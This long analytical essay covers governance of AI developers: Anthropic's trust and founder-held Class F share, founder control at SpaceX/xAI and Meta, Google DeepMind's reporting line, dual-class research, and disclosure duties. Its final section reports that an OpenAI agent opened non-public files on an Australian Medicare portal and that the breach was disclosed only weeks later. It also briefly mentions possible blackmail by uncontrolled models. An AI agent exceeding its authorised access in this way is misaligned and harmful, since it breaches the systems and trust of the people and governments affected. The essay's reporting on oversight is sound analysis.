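The trust is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* names former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and national security expert Richard Fontaine as fellow trustees.

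The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T. The trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who fill four of the board's seven seats. Class T stock pays nothing and carries no vote on other stockholder matters. The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, but the leaders can ignore the advice.

The trust's choices hold a majority of only one seat, so they lose the vote if a single Class T director sides with the other three directors. The word "generally" also leaves room for exceptions, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, treats one of the four seats as a special case. If the trust's choice for that seat is limited in any way, the trust could lose its majority.

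In December 2023 a spokesperson for Anthropic said that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", or any other employee, even once it had its full powers. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quotes the statement, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reads the 2026 filing in much the same way. The statement is accurate, but the directors the trustees elect can dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the trustees can replace directors who won't. The trustees cannot give those directors orders, because a Class T director owes the same duties to the company as any other director.

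### What the founders kept

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, of which the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
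| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The only Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the seven founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. It carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, however many other shares Anthropic issues. Those matters include the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, and the majority decides how to cast the Class F votes.

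The founders also vote their own Class A shares. Each kept about 3.2% of that class after the offering, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian report. Class A shares carry the remaining 49.9% of general votes, so each founder's stake carries about 1.6% of the total. The seven stakes add up to about 11%, and the Class F share brings the founders to about 61%. Astera puts their total at 51.1%, which seems too low, since it would leave out nearly all the votes on their own shares.

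They own much less of the company than that. Financial Express lists between 241 and 245 million Class A shares for each founder at the end of September, including some stock options. After the sales in the offering, the seven had about 1.68 billion of the 13.22 billion shares outstanding, or roughly 13%. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If they gave it all away now, and the charities voted as they liked, the founders would still be in control, with about 52% of the votes.

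Any four founders can direct the Class F share, and with it they can outvote the other three and every outside investor combined. Dario Amodei therefore needs three other founders to agree with him, or two more if his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair, sides with him. A founder who personally holds most of the votes doesn't face this limit. But the seven founders left OpenAI together and have stayed together since, so they may not judge independently of one another.

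The number of founders needed for control also falls as founders leave, so with five remaining, three would be enough. Reuters reports that the Class F share disappears once most of the founders have gone, and that the board then divides into three groups that serve three-year terms. Staggered terms slow down anyone trying to take over a board through elections. Mowshowitz expects the founders' control to outlast the period in which Anthropic thinks AI will change the world most. If he is right, the trust will gain sole control of the company only after the decisions it was created for have been made.

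### Dismissing Dario Amodei

If the Class T directors concluded that Dario Amodei had misled them, four of the board's seven votes would be enough to remove him as chief executive. If he and Daniela Amodei both recused themselves because of their conflict of interest, three of the remaining five votes would probably be enough.

If Anthropic's board dismissed its chief executive, he would probably remain a director. The founders' votes decide who fills the seats outside the trust's control, and his seat is presumably one of them. His successor might therefore report to a board that included him. At OpenAI, the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 were also able to remove him and Greg Brockman from the board.

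Mowshowitz reads the filing as also letting the founders overrule the trust itself if employees join them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. When OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back, they could only threaten to leave. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's staff could also hold a formal vote, which would make a revolt more orderly but also more likely to succeed. The employees with the most Class E votes have promised to give away much of their stock, so they have less personal wealth at stake than most, though they may care a lot about how much their charities receive.

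During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. TheWrap asked a similar question of Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, and she answered, "Yes, I think we could." The trust elected only one of five directors at that time, so Israel's answer was fairly safe. Hadfield's answer fits the present board better. It is also more encouraging for anyone who wants the trust to be a check, because a board that could never dismiss the chief executive would be a weak one.

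The Class T directors would win the vote, but the founders would have the better chance of prevailing over the following weeks if the staff sided with them. The directors would need three things that OpenAI's board lacked in 2023: evidence they had checked, a successor who had agreed to serve, and an explanation they could give in public.

### Delaying a dangerous model

The structure works best when the founders want to wait. Outside stockholders can't outvote them or replace most of the board, and the directors of a public benefit corporation may accept a loss to serve its purpose. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns investors in the filing that it may delay or abandon opportunities for this reason.

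If the Class T directors think a model is too dangerous to release, they can order the chief executive to delay it, because the board has authority over management, but they would need to know about the danger in time. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience from an industry that cannot sell a drug until a regulator has approved it. But neither man is an AI researcher, so they depend on the company's staff to tell them what a model can do. OpenAI's safety committee has a similar weakness, but OpenAI must notify California before it materially changes that committee's authority.

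The trustees are in a weaker position if the directors they elected favour a release. They would have to remove those directors, find others willing to serve, and elect them, which might take weeks, while Anthropic could release a model in an afternoon. The trust therefore has more influence over how the company handles its next model than over one about to be released.

A long delay would also be extremely expensive. Bercea puts Anthropic's spending commitments, mainly for computing, at about $900.9 billion. That is roughly eleven years of revenue at the October 2026 rate of about $81 billion a year. Sales are growing quickly and the payments run into the 2030s, but a company with such bills can't stop selling its best product for long. Anthropic does have money in hand, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from its public offering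 and a concurrent private sale of shares.

The buyers in that private sale included several of Anthropic's suppliers. Google and Nvidia each bought about $10 billion of stock. Broadcom, which supplies equipment to Anthropic and offers to finance its payments, bought about $1 billion. They all received non-voting Class N shares, so they cannot vote against a delay. But a supplier that Anthropic cannot easily replace has leverage similar to Microsoft's at OpenAI in 2023. Microsoft had no vote there either, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff did more than any vote to bring Altman back.

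The founders would also lose money from a delay. Each still has shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper. If the founders keep their charitable pledges, charities would bear $1.6 billion of each loss and the founder $400 million. The trustees would lose nothing, which is the best argument for letting people like them choose the directors who decide whether to delay.

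Going public also made it easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit against the mission. In an unlisted company, shareholders need 2% of the stock to bring such a suit, which was over $19 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. In a listed company they need $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price, and thousands of investors could meet that threshold. Some might sue because they think Anthropic has neglected safety, but shareholders are more likely to complain about lost profits.

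### Selling the company

A merger in Delaware normally needs the approval of both the board and the stockholders. At Anthropic, the trust's Class T directors can therefore block a sale by voting against it on the board, and the founders can block one with the Class F share. The trustees have no general vote on a sale, so they would have to rely on their directors.

Outside investors could not force or prevent a sale. A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general votes. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that its structure could obstruct a merger or an attempt to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The company also warns that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders.

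The arrangement protects the mission better on this decision than on the other two, because two groups with different interests must both agree. Either group can block a sale to a buyer who cares only about profit, or to a government or rival that wants the technology for its own ends. But either could also block a sale that would make the world safer, such as a merger with a more careful developer.

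### How the trust could lose its powers

Before the offering, Anthropic's rules already let stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed. The company called these provisions a "failsafe". AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that scrutinises AI developers, complained that Anthropic had described them only vaguely, and its author obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware to find the voting thresholds. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the newsletter's post on the charter, concluded that the author's concerns all still stood in some form, but that finding nothing worse was "a small positive update".

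A failsafe of this kind is defensible because trustees can become negligent or fanatical like anybody else, and without one nobody could correct them. Its danger to the trust depends on who can assemble the majority. If the founders' 61% counts in the vote, outside investors, with only 39%, cannot change the trust without them. If the threshold were two-thirds or more, the founders could not change the trust alone either. They would need help from investors or, as Mowshowitz reads the new terms, from the staff.

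Anthropic has also allowed for the Class T stock to disappear or pass to someone else, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Reuters reports that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company has reworded it once. Willison (2026) found in the company's old filings that the 2021 charter referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". A court would find it hard to identify a breach of either version, so the purpose would offer much less protection without the trust.

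### How independent the trust is

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. When the company announced the trust in 2023, it said trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their successors, which should weaken the founders' influence over time. TheWrap described two early trustees, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson, as connected to effective altruism, a movement close to Anthropic's leadership. Later trustees include a former central banker and a Harvard physicist, who have their own reputations to protect and owe the founders much less.

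The newer trustees are probably more independent, but they may know less about AI. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, could have questioned Anthropic's engineers in detail. Bernanke has valuable experience running an institution in a crisis, but he would presumably have to ask somebody else whether a safety test was any good.

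The trust also took longer than it had to before using its full appointment rights. In December 2023 it elected one of the five directors, and its right to elect three had not yet taken effect. Until it used its full rights, the trust had far less influence than its design implied, and customers and regulators who took comfort from it were relying mostly on the founders.

Anthropic has used the trust's power to weaken another check. Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" when one holder or group can elect most of its directors, and exempts it from some governance rules. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of its directors. Its nominating committee therefore doesn't have to be made up only of independent directors, and Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei on it.

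A nominating committee normally finds and recommends new directors, so a founder now helps to pick candidates for a board that is supposed to supervise the founders. The damage is limited, because the founders can already decide who fills the three other seats, and the trust does not have to accept the committee's suggestions for its own four. But busy trustees may well start from the committee's list. Anthropic could have left the founder off the committee without giving up anything important. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who is Anthropic's lead independent director, would be a natural person to run the search.

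### Why Anthropic says it needs this structure

In the filing, Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It calls the Class F share a way to serve the public good without giving in to market pressure, and says it has "a low-ego, truth-seeking environment". When Reuters asked about the structure in September and October, Anthropic declined to comment.

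The trust already insulates the company from its investors, since it elects most of the directors whatever investors want. There is a good case for this insulation, because OpenAI's investors helped to reverse the board's decision in 2023, and public stockholders might press Anthropic to release a model early. The Class F share adds protection for the founders' three seats and for votes on matters such as mergers, which protects the founders from investors and, to some extent, from the trust.

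The rest of the case depends on the founders' character. Staff who work with them every day may have good grounds for thinking them honest, but outsiders have only the company's word for its low-ego culture. Kevin Frazier called the trust a gamble on the character of its trustees, and the Class F share is a similar gamble on the seven founders, who wrote its terms.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its written plan for handling dangerous abilities in its models. The policy included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind, until Anthropic removed it in February 2026. Two months earlier, while the pledge was still in force, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score of the twelve companies in their study.

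According to Mowshowitz's summary of the filing, Anthropic holds that any slowdown has to be industry-wide. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will not slow its progress alone. Its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its competitors if it fails at this. The argument against slowing down alone has some force, because if the most cautious developer stops and the others carry on, the world may get the same dangerous models slightly later, from less careful people.

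But competitors existed when Anthropic made the pledge, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is hard. If every developer makes the same argument, nobody stops. A company can also pause by itself, as OpenAI did when it paused training twice in 2026 without waiting for anyone. Those pauses were short and meant to fix particular faults, so they don't show that a company could withstand a year-long pause. They do suggest that Anthropic could have replaced its pledge with a narrower promise, such as a pause of up to a month after a serious failure of containment.

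The trust had no veto over the change. The trustees could advise against it beforehand and replace directors who had supported it afterwards, but both are imprecise ways to influence a policy's wording. An outsider judging the trust would want to know what the trustees advised and whether any director voted against the change. A developer that wanted such a pledge to last could put it in its charter, or promise a state government that it would keep the pledge, as OpenAI did with its safety committee's powers.

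Calling the removal a lie would be unfair on this evidence, because Anthropic changed a public document and anyone could see that the pledge had gone. To show that the original promise was dishonest, a critic would need evidence that the founders never meant to keep it, such as private notes like Brockman's from 2017. People who joined Anthropic or defended it because of the pledge still have a reasonable complaint, and they now know that the company's other voluntary commitments can change in the same way.

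### Other complaints about candour

Mowshowitz makes a different charge, that the prospectus plays down both the danger of advanced AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly. Anthropic has warned elsewhere that AI could kill everyone, so investors may be getting a milder account than the public.

The filing does address the subject, however. According to the Wall Street Journal's account of a draft, which Mowshowitz quotes, the listed risks include uncertainty over how Anthropic will prevent its models from causing harm, and even possible blackmail by uncontrolled models. Lawyers also tend to write prospectuses in flat language. The complaint is therefore about emphasis, and readers can check it against the document, which makes it much less serious than withholding a fact from a board.

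AI Lab Watch's complaint about the failsafe bears more directly on the kind of candour that overseers need. Anthropic publicised the trust as a safeguard and disclosed that a majority could weaken it, but an outsider had to request the charter to learn what majority was required. Similarly, McCandlish confirmed the non-disparagement terms in Anthropic's severance agreements only after the scandal at OpenAI.

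Nothing here about Anthropic's founders resembles the sworn accusations that four of Altman's former colleagues made against him. That is some evidence in the founders' favour, but outsiders have had far fewer chances to find anything. Nobody seems to have examined the founders' dealings with their board and trustees the way Musk's lawyers examined OpenAI's leaders.

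## Founder control at xAI and Meta

Elon Musk personally controls most of the votes at SpaceX, which now owns his AI company xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg personally controls most of the votes at Meta. Neither needs anyone else's agreement, whereas a founder of Anthropic who wants to use the Class F share has to persuade some of the other founders.

The founders of xAI and Meta keep control through supervoting shares. Their Class B shares have ten votes each, while the public's Class A shares have one. In a company with 110 shares, ten Class B shares would have as many votes as the other hundred shares combined, so a founder needs to own only slightly more than 9% of such a company to outvote everyone else. With that majority, the founder can elect the directors who are supposed to supervise the founder.

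### Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX sold shares to the public in mid-2026. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that June, puts Musk's share of the votes after the offering at 82.4%, and Barchart's *Elon Musk Owns Nearly Half of SpaceX* puts his economic stake at 48.4%. Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which meant five of the eight at the time of the offering. The two classes vote together on the rest, so Musk can choose those as well.

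Musk could sell most of his shares and still control the board. A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so a sale shrinks Class B instead of giving the buyer ten votes per share. According to the filing, other people held fewer than 500 million Class B shares. If they kept them, Musk could continue to elect most of the directors with slightly more Class B shares than they held, or about 4% of the company. He can also leave Class B shares to his family with their votes intact. Anthropic's Class F share, by contrast, lapses once most of the founders have left.

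SpaceX's charter protects Musk more than supervoting shares usually would, because only a vote of the Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. In *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026), Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk says such a clause is uncommon because boards can usually dismiss a chief executive. SpaceX's directors lack the authority that OpenAI's directors had when they dismissed Altman, although OpenAI's directors could not make their decision hold.

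Large investors objected before the offering. Overseers of investment funds wrote in a letter, reported by Fortune (2026), that "as a mathematical matter" Musk could be fired only if he voted against himself. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, also wrote to the company, warning that buyers of Class A shares would have little or no voice even as their economic stake grew (CII, 2026). SpaceX defends the arrangement by calling Musk "a driving force behind our growth, innovation, and operational success".

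In July 2025, Musk said he wanted enough control over Tesla, his car company, to steer it well, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy", according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Under SpaceX's charter, however, he has so much control that he can't be thrown out.

Courts have also handled claims that Musk misled investors. According to SpaceX's filing, he paid a $20 million penalty in 2018 and gave up Tesla's chairmanship for three years, after the SEC alleged that his posts about taking Tesla private were false and misleading. He neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In March 2026 a jury found that two statements he made in 2022, while he was buying Twitter, broke securities law. The jury found in his favour on a third statement and on an alleged scheme to defraud, and he asked the judge to overturn the findings against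 him.

### How Musk's companies bought one another

xAI began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that state records showed it had dropped that status by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. xAI does not seem to have explained the change publicly. Without that status, there was no formal check on Musk's priorities except the duties that any company's directors owe.

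Musk then moved xAI through three deals with his other companies, and a fourth is under negotiation.

| Deal | Who approved it | Who stepped out | How the companies set the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI buys X, March 2025 | Musk controlled both sides | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | Musk announced values of $80 billion for xAI and $33 billion for X |
| Tesla invests $2 billion in xAI, January 2026 | Tesla, after an inconclusive advisory vote of its shareholders | Unclear | Tesla said it paid the same terms as other investors in the round |
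| SpaceX buys xAI, February 2026 | Musk controlled both sides | Unclear | An exchange of shares at reported values of $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI |
| Tesla and SpaceX merge (proposed) | Two committees, both boards and Tesla's shareholders would have to | Elon Musk and his brother Kimbal | The committees are negotiating |

xAI's purchase of X, formerly Twitter, had the weakest safeguards. Reuters reported at the time that Musk informed xAI's investors about the deal without asking for their approval. If the $33 billion price was too high, X's shareholders gained at the expense of xAI's other shareholders.

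Tesla's investment was easier to defend, because outside investors were buying the same shares at the same time. It has also gained value on paper. Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* (2026) notes that the xAI stake became SpaceX stock. Tesla held about 19 million SpaceX shares in May, worth nearly $2.6 billion at the expected offer price of $135. Still, Tesla's shareholders had not clearly endorsed the purchase. In November 2025 more of them voted for it than against, but many abstained, and Tesla's rules count abstentions as votes against.

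It is harder to say who at SpaceX could judge xAI's price independently. At the reported values, xAI's owners received a fifth of the combined company. Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director since 2010, runs the investment firm Valor, which leases computing equipment to xAI. Three leases commit an xAI subsidiary to pay Valor about $20.2 billion in total, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Gracias therefore had a strong interest in xAI finding a wealthy owner. It is unclear whether he or Musk abstained from the board's decision.

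SpaceX has since said that its audit committee will review deals with insiders, and that members may not help review their own deals. This is an improvement, though some transactions count as approved in advance. SpaceX says its contracts with Tesla are on terms at least as favourable to it as terms with unrelated parties would be. It gives no such assurance when describing xAI's purchases from Tesla, which were larger and came to $506 million in 2025. SpaceX's charter also lets Musk take most business opportunities to another of his companies without offering them to SpaceX first.

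A poor process can still produce a fair price. In 2016, Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar company that Musk chaired, without forming an independent board committee. A Delaware judge later criticised Musk's involvement but held that Tesla had paid a fair price, and the state's Supreme Court agreed in 2023.

### What the Tesla pay case examined

The litigation over Musk's pay at Tesla is a better guide to how courts judge directors' independence. In 2018 Tesla's board granted him stock options worth up to about $56 billion if the company met a series of targets. A shareholder with nine shares sued. Musk had about 22% of the votes, so he could not elect directors on his own.

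In January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that Musk had nevertheless controlled the decision about his pay. She examined the directors' friendships and business dealings with him, how much of their wealth they owed to him, and whether they had bargained with him. Gracias had invested heavily in Musk's companies and gone on holiday with Musk's family. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired the compensation committee, had known Musk for years and invested in his companies. Tesla's general counsel, who worked on the plan, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. McCormick found that Musk had largely set the terms and the timetable, and that the committee had hardly negotiated.

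Tesla's outside shareholders had approved the grant by a large majority. McCormick gave this little weight because Tesla had described the directors to them as independent and left out important facts about how the terms were set. Musk and the directors therefore had to prove that both the process and the price were fair. They argued that the board had acted independently, that the targets were ambitious, and that shareholders had become much richer. The targets were ambitious, but McCormick was not persuaded and cancelled the grant.

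Shareholders voted for the package again in June 2024, but McCormick held that the vote could not revive it. In December 2025 Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package and awarded $1 in nominal damages. The justices held that cancelling the whole grant was too extreme because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work. They disagreed about whether he and the directors had done wrong and did not settle the question, so the ruling did not establish that the directors were independent.

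Two of those directors now help oversee his pay at SpaceX. Ehrenpreis was due to chair its compensation and nominating committee, with Gracias and Luke Nosek as the other members. SpaceX classes Ehrenpreis and Nosek as independent, but not Gracias. As a controlled company, it may still put him on the committee.

A shareholder with nine shares could not bring a similar case at SpaceX. Texas, where the company is incorporated, lets it require shareholders to hold 3% of the stock, worth about $53 billion at the offer price, before they sue on its behalf. SpaceX's bylaws also rule out jury trials, bar class actions unless the company agrees to them, and send some disputes to private arbitration. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Mint that the company was "closing off every possible avenue" for shareholders to have influence. Regulators can still act against the company,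 and shareholders can still sell their stock.

### The proposed merger with Tesla

SpaceX and Tesla have put more safeguards in place for their merger talks than Musk's companies did when xAI changed owners. On 20 October 2026, Musk disclosed that each company had formed a committee of independent directors and said he could not join their discussions. He called the arrangement "an odd kabuki dance", according to International Business Times Australia's *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026) reports that the companies gave no agreed terms in their filings.

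Musk has a financial reason to prefer a deal that favours SpaceX. He owns about a fifth of Tesla and nearly half of SpaceX, so he gains roughly 28 cents for every dollar that an exchange ratio unfavourable to Tesla moves from its shareholders to SpaceX's. He has publicly said he supports a merger, so the committee members know what he wants.

Singh reports in *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger* that the Financial Times has identified five directors who are guiding the talks: Roelof Botha and Randy Glein for SpaceX, and Robyn Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung for Tesla. Ehrenpreis, who sits on both boards, is sensibly not among them. The committees have also hired different banks. But a court might question the independence of Botha, who joined PayPal in 2000, when Musk was running the company that became PayPal. It might also question Denholm's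 independence, since McCormick found that most of her wealth came from her pay as a Tesla director. Denholm has rejected the suggestion that she is not independent.

Tesla's shareholders would make the final decision for Tesla. Musk says approval needs the votes of half of all Tesla's shares, not just half of those voted. International Business Times UK's *Musk Says Tesla and SpaceX Have Merger Committees* notes that this is not a "majority of the minority" vote, which would exclude his shares. If he voted his 20% in favour, the deal would need the support of only three-eighths of the other shares. At SpaceX, Musk's own votes would decide the outcome, so the other shareholders depend almost entirely on the committee.

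### Meta

Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal published by the investor network PRI, puts his voting power at more than 61%. Attendance figures for the annual meeting of 27 May 2026 are consistent with that estimate (Meta, 2026). The Class B shares at the meeting, nearly all of them his, carried about 61% of the company's total votes and 66% of the votes present. A proposal he opposed would have lost with 34% of the votes present even if every Class A share there had supported it.

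Shareholders rejected all the outside investors' proposals at that meeting, Barchart (2026) reports. Such results show little about the views of anyone except Zuckerberg. Investors once asked Meta to publish results separately for each class of share, but the proposal failed with 17.13% of votes in favour, according to PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*. If Class B voted solidly against it and turnout was similar to that of 2026, about half of the Class A votes supported it.

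Outside shareholders have been more united against Meta's share structure. In 2019 Business Insider reported that about 83% of their votes supported ending it. They do not oppose Zuckerberg on everything. ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026) estimates that a 2025 human-rights proposal won just over 46% of the votes outside his control. Investors who backed the proposal wrote the filing.

Much less is known about what Meta's board has done about AI safety. Meta's 2025 framework for its most capable models leaves risk review to senior decision-makers at the company and does not seem to give the board a veto. There is no public sign that the directors have ever delayed a model or ordered changes to it. They may have pressed Zuckerberg in private, but he can replace any director who presses too hard. A director may also hope for a job at Meta. Dina Powell McCormick became a director in 2025 and soon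 joined the management team, where she helps lead Meta's computing business, according to Meta's proxy statement (2026). The prospect of such a move could make other directors less willing to disagree with a founder, though hers does not show that she was lenient as a director.

### Google DeepMind's corporate superiors

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders, who included Demis Hassabis, wanted a body outside Google to oversee them and spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks without agreeing.

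Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. If Hassabis misled his superiors, Pichai could dismiss him without a shareholder vote, and Google could keep the computers running and most of the staff working. This is a much stronger check on a laboratory's leader than SpaceX has.

But the check serves Alphabet. If Pichai wanted to release a model that Hassabis thought unsafe, Hassabis could argue or resign, but he has no independent board to appeal to. Alphabet has supervoting shares too, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half the votes. They could probably protect a cautious Pichai from impatient investors, or replace him with someone less cautious.

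### What the research can tell

The best argument for founder control, as at Anthropic, is that it can shield costly safety decisions from investors. Musk has made a related argument about Tesla, saying he needed more votes to feel comfortable building AI there because activist investors might otherwise take over the company.

But if a delay cut SpaceX's value by 1% from about $2 trillion, Musk would lose nearly $10 billion on paper. He might accept that loss, and he has enough votes to either delay the model or release it, even if every other director and shareholder objected.

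Most research on supervoting shares measures returns to investors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a comparison by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, of American technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with similar listed stocks. Over their first three years, companies with more than one class of share beat the comparison stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This counts against the idea that supervoting shares are simply bad for investors, but it does not show that they cause good returns, because the founders of the most promising companies are best placed to insist on them.

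Studies of older companies are less favourable. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, published an analysis of 157 companies that had listed with two classes of share, 71 of which had set a date or event for ending the arrangement. Companies with and without such a provision had similar valuations soon after listing, but after seven years or more, those without one traded at a significant discount to the others. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie studied American dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003 and found that the wider the gap between insiders' voting power and their ownership, the more chief executives were paid and the worse their acquisitions were. These findings are also correlations, but the one on acquisitions is relevant to Elon Musk, whose companies have bought one another.

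None of these studies tested whether founders with supervoting shares make safer decisions, and only a handful of such founders run leading AI companies, so there is little data. Jackson's results do support a time limit on the extra votes. The proposal at Meta would phase them out within about seven years, or another period that the board could justify. A narrower reform would let founders keep their votes on takeovers and directors' elections but allow a majority of independent directors to dismiss a chief executive who had deceived them. A controlling founder could still replace those directors afterwards, but only publicly and after the reasons for his dismissal were on record.

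## Duties to tell outsiders: the Australian Medicare breach, audits and disclosure laws

Founders with enough votes, such as Musk and Zuckerberg, can replace their boards but not a government. Governments can fine a company or, with the right law, stop it from releasing a model. But they rarely see what happens inside AI companies, so they usually depend on the companies to report accidents. In 2026 OpenAI waited about four weeks to tell Australia that one of its AI agents had broken into a government website, and no law seems to have required it to tell Australia.

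### What OpenAI told Australia, and when

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of old test and training runs. On 10 September, the team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave parliament in November.

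OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public two weeks later and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. On 6 October Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Our response here was not good enough".

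Twelve weeks passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for roughly the first eight, so a legal reporting deadline would have shortened only the last four. To shorten the first eight, OpenAI needed to notice sooner what its agent was doing. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the committee OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. New South Wales officials could easily have contradicted the 48-hour claim if it was wrong.

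The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia first saw the email about a day and a half after it arrived and rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. Reporting laws therefore need to name a recipient who will read the report and pass it on.

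### Who decided to wait

Nobody has publicly identified the person at OpenAI who decided when to tell Australia. Kwon gave the committee one explanation for the delay and another for the choice of inbox. OpenAI "wanted to understand more of the facts" first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, and staff saw the breach as a technical matter, so they wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Both explanations are plausible, but a company can confirm that its agent entered a government system long before it understands everything the agent did there.

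Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a rewritten news report. There is no public evidence that Altman knew of the breach by then. If he knew and said nothing, that would be a serious lack of candour towards a government. If he did not know, OpenAI's staff had known for weeks about a break-in at a government website without telling their chief executive before he met that government's deputy leader. Kwon's account of staff treating it as a technical matter fits the second possibility better. Altman declined to appear before the committee and sent Kwon.

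OpenAI also deserves some credit for disclosing the breach. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that it might never have come to light without the company's email. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported in *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي* that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that reporting such incidents was at their discretion. A company determined to hide the breach could have kept quiet, so the evidence points more to slowness and poor judgment than to concealment.

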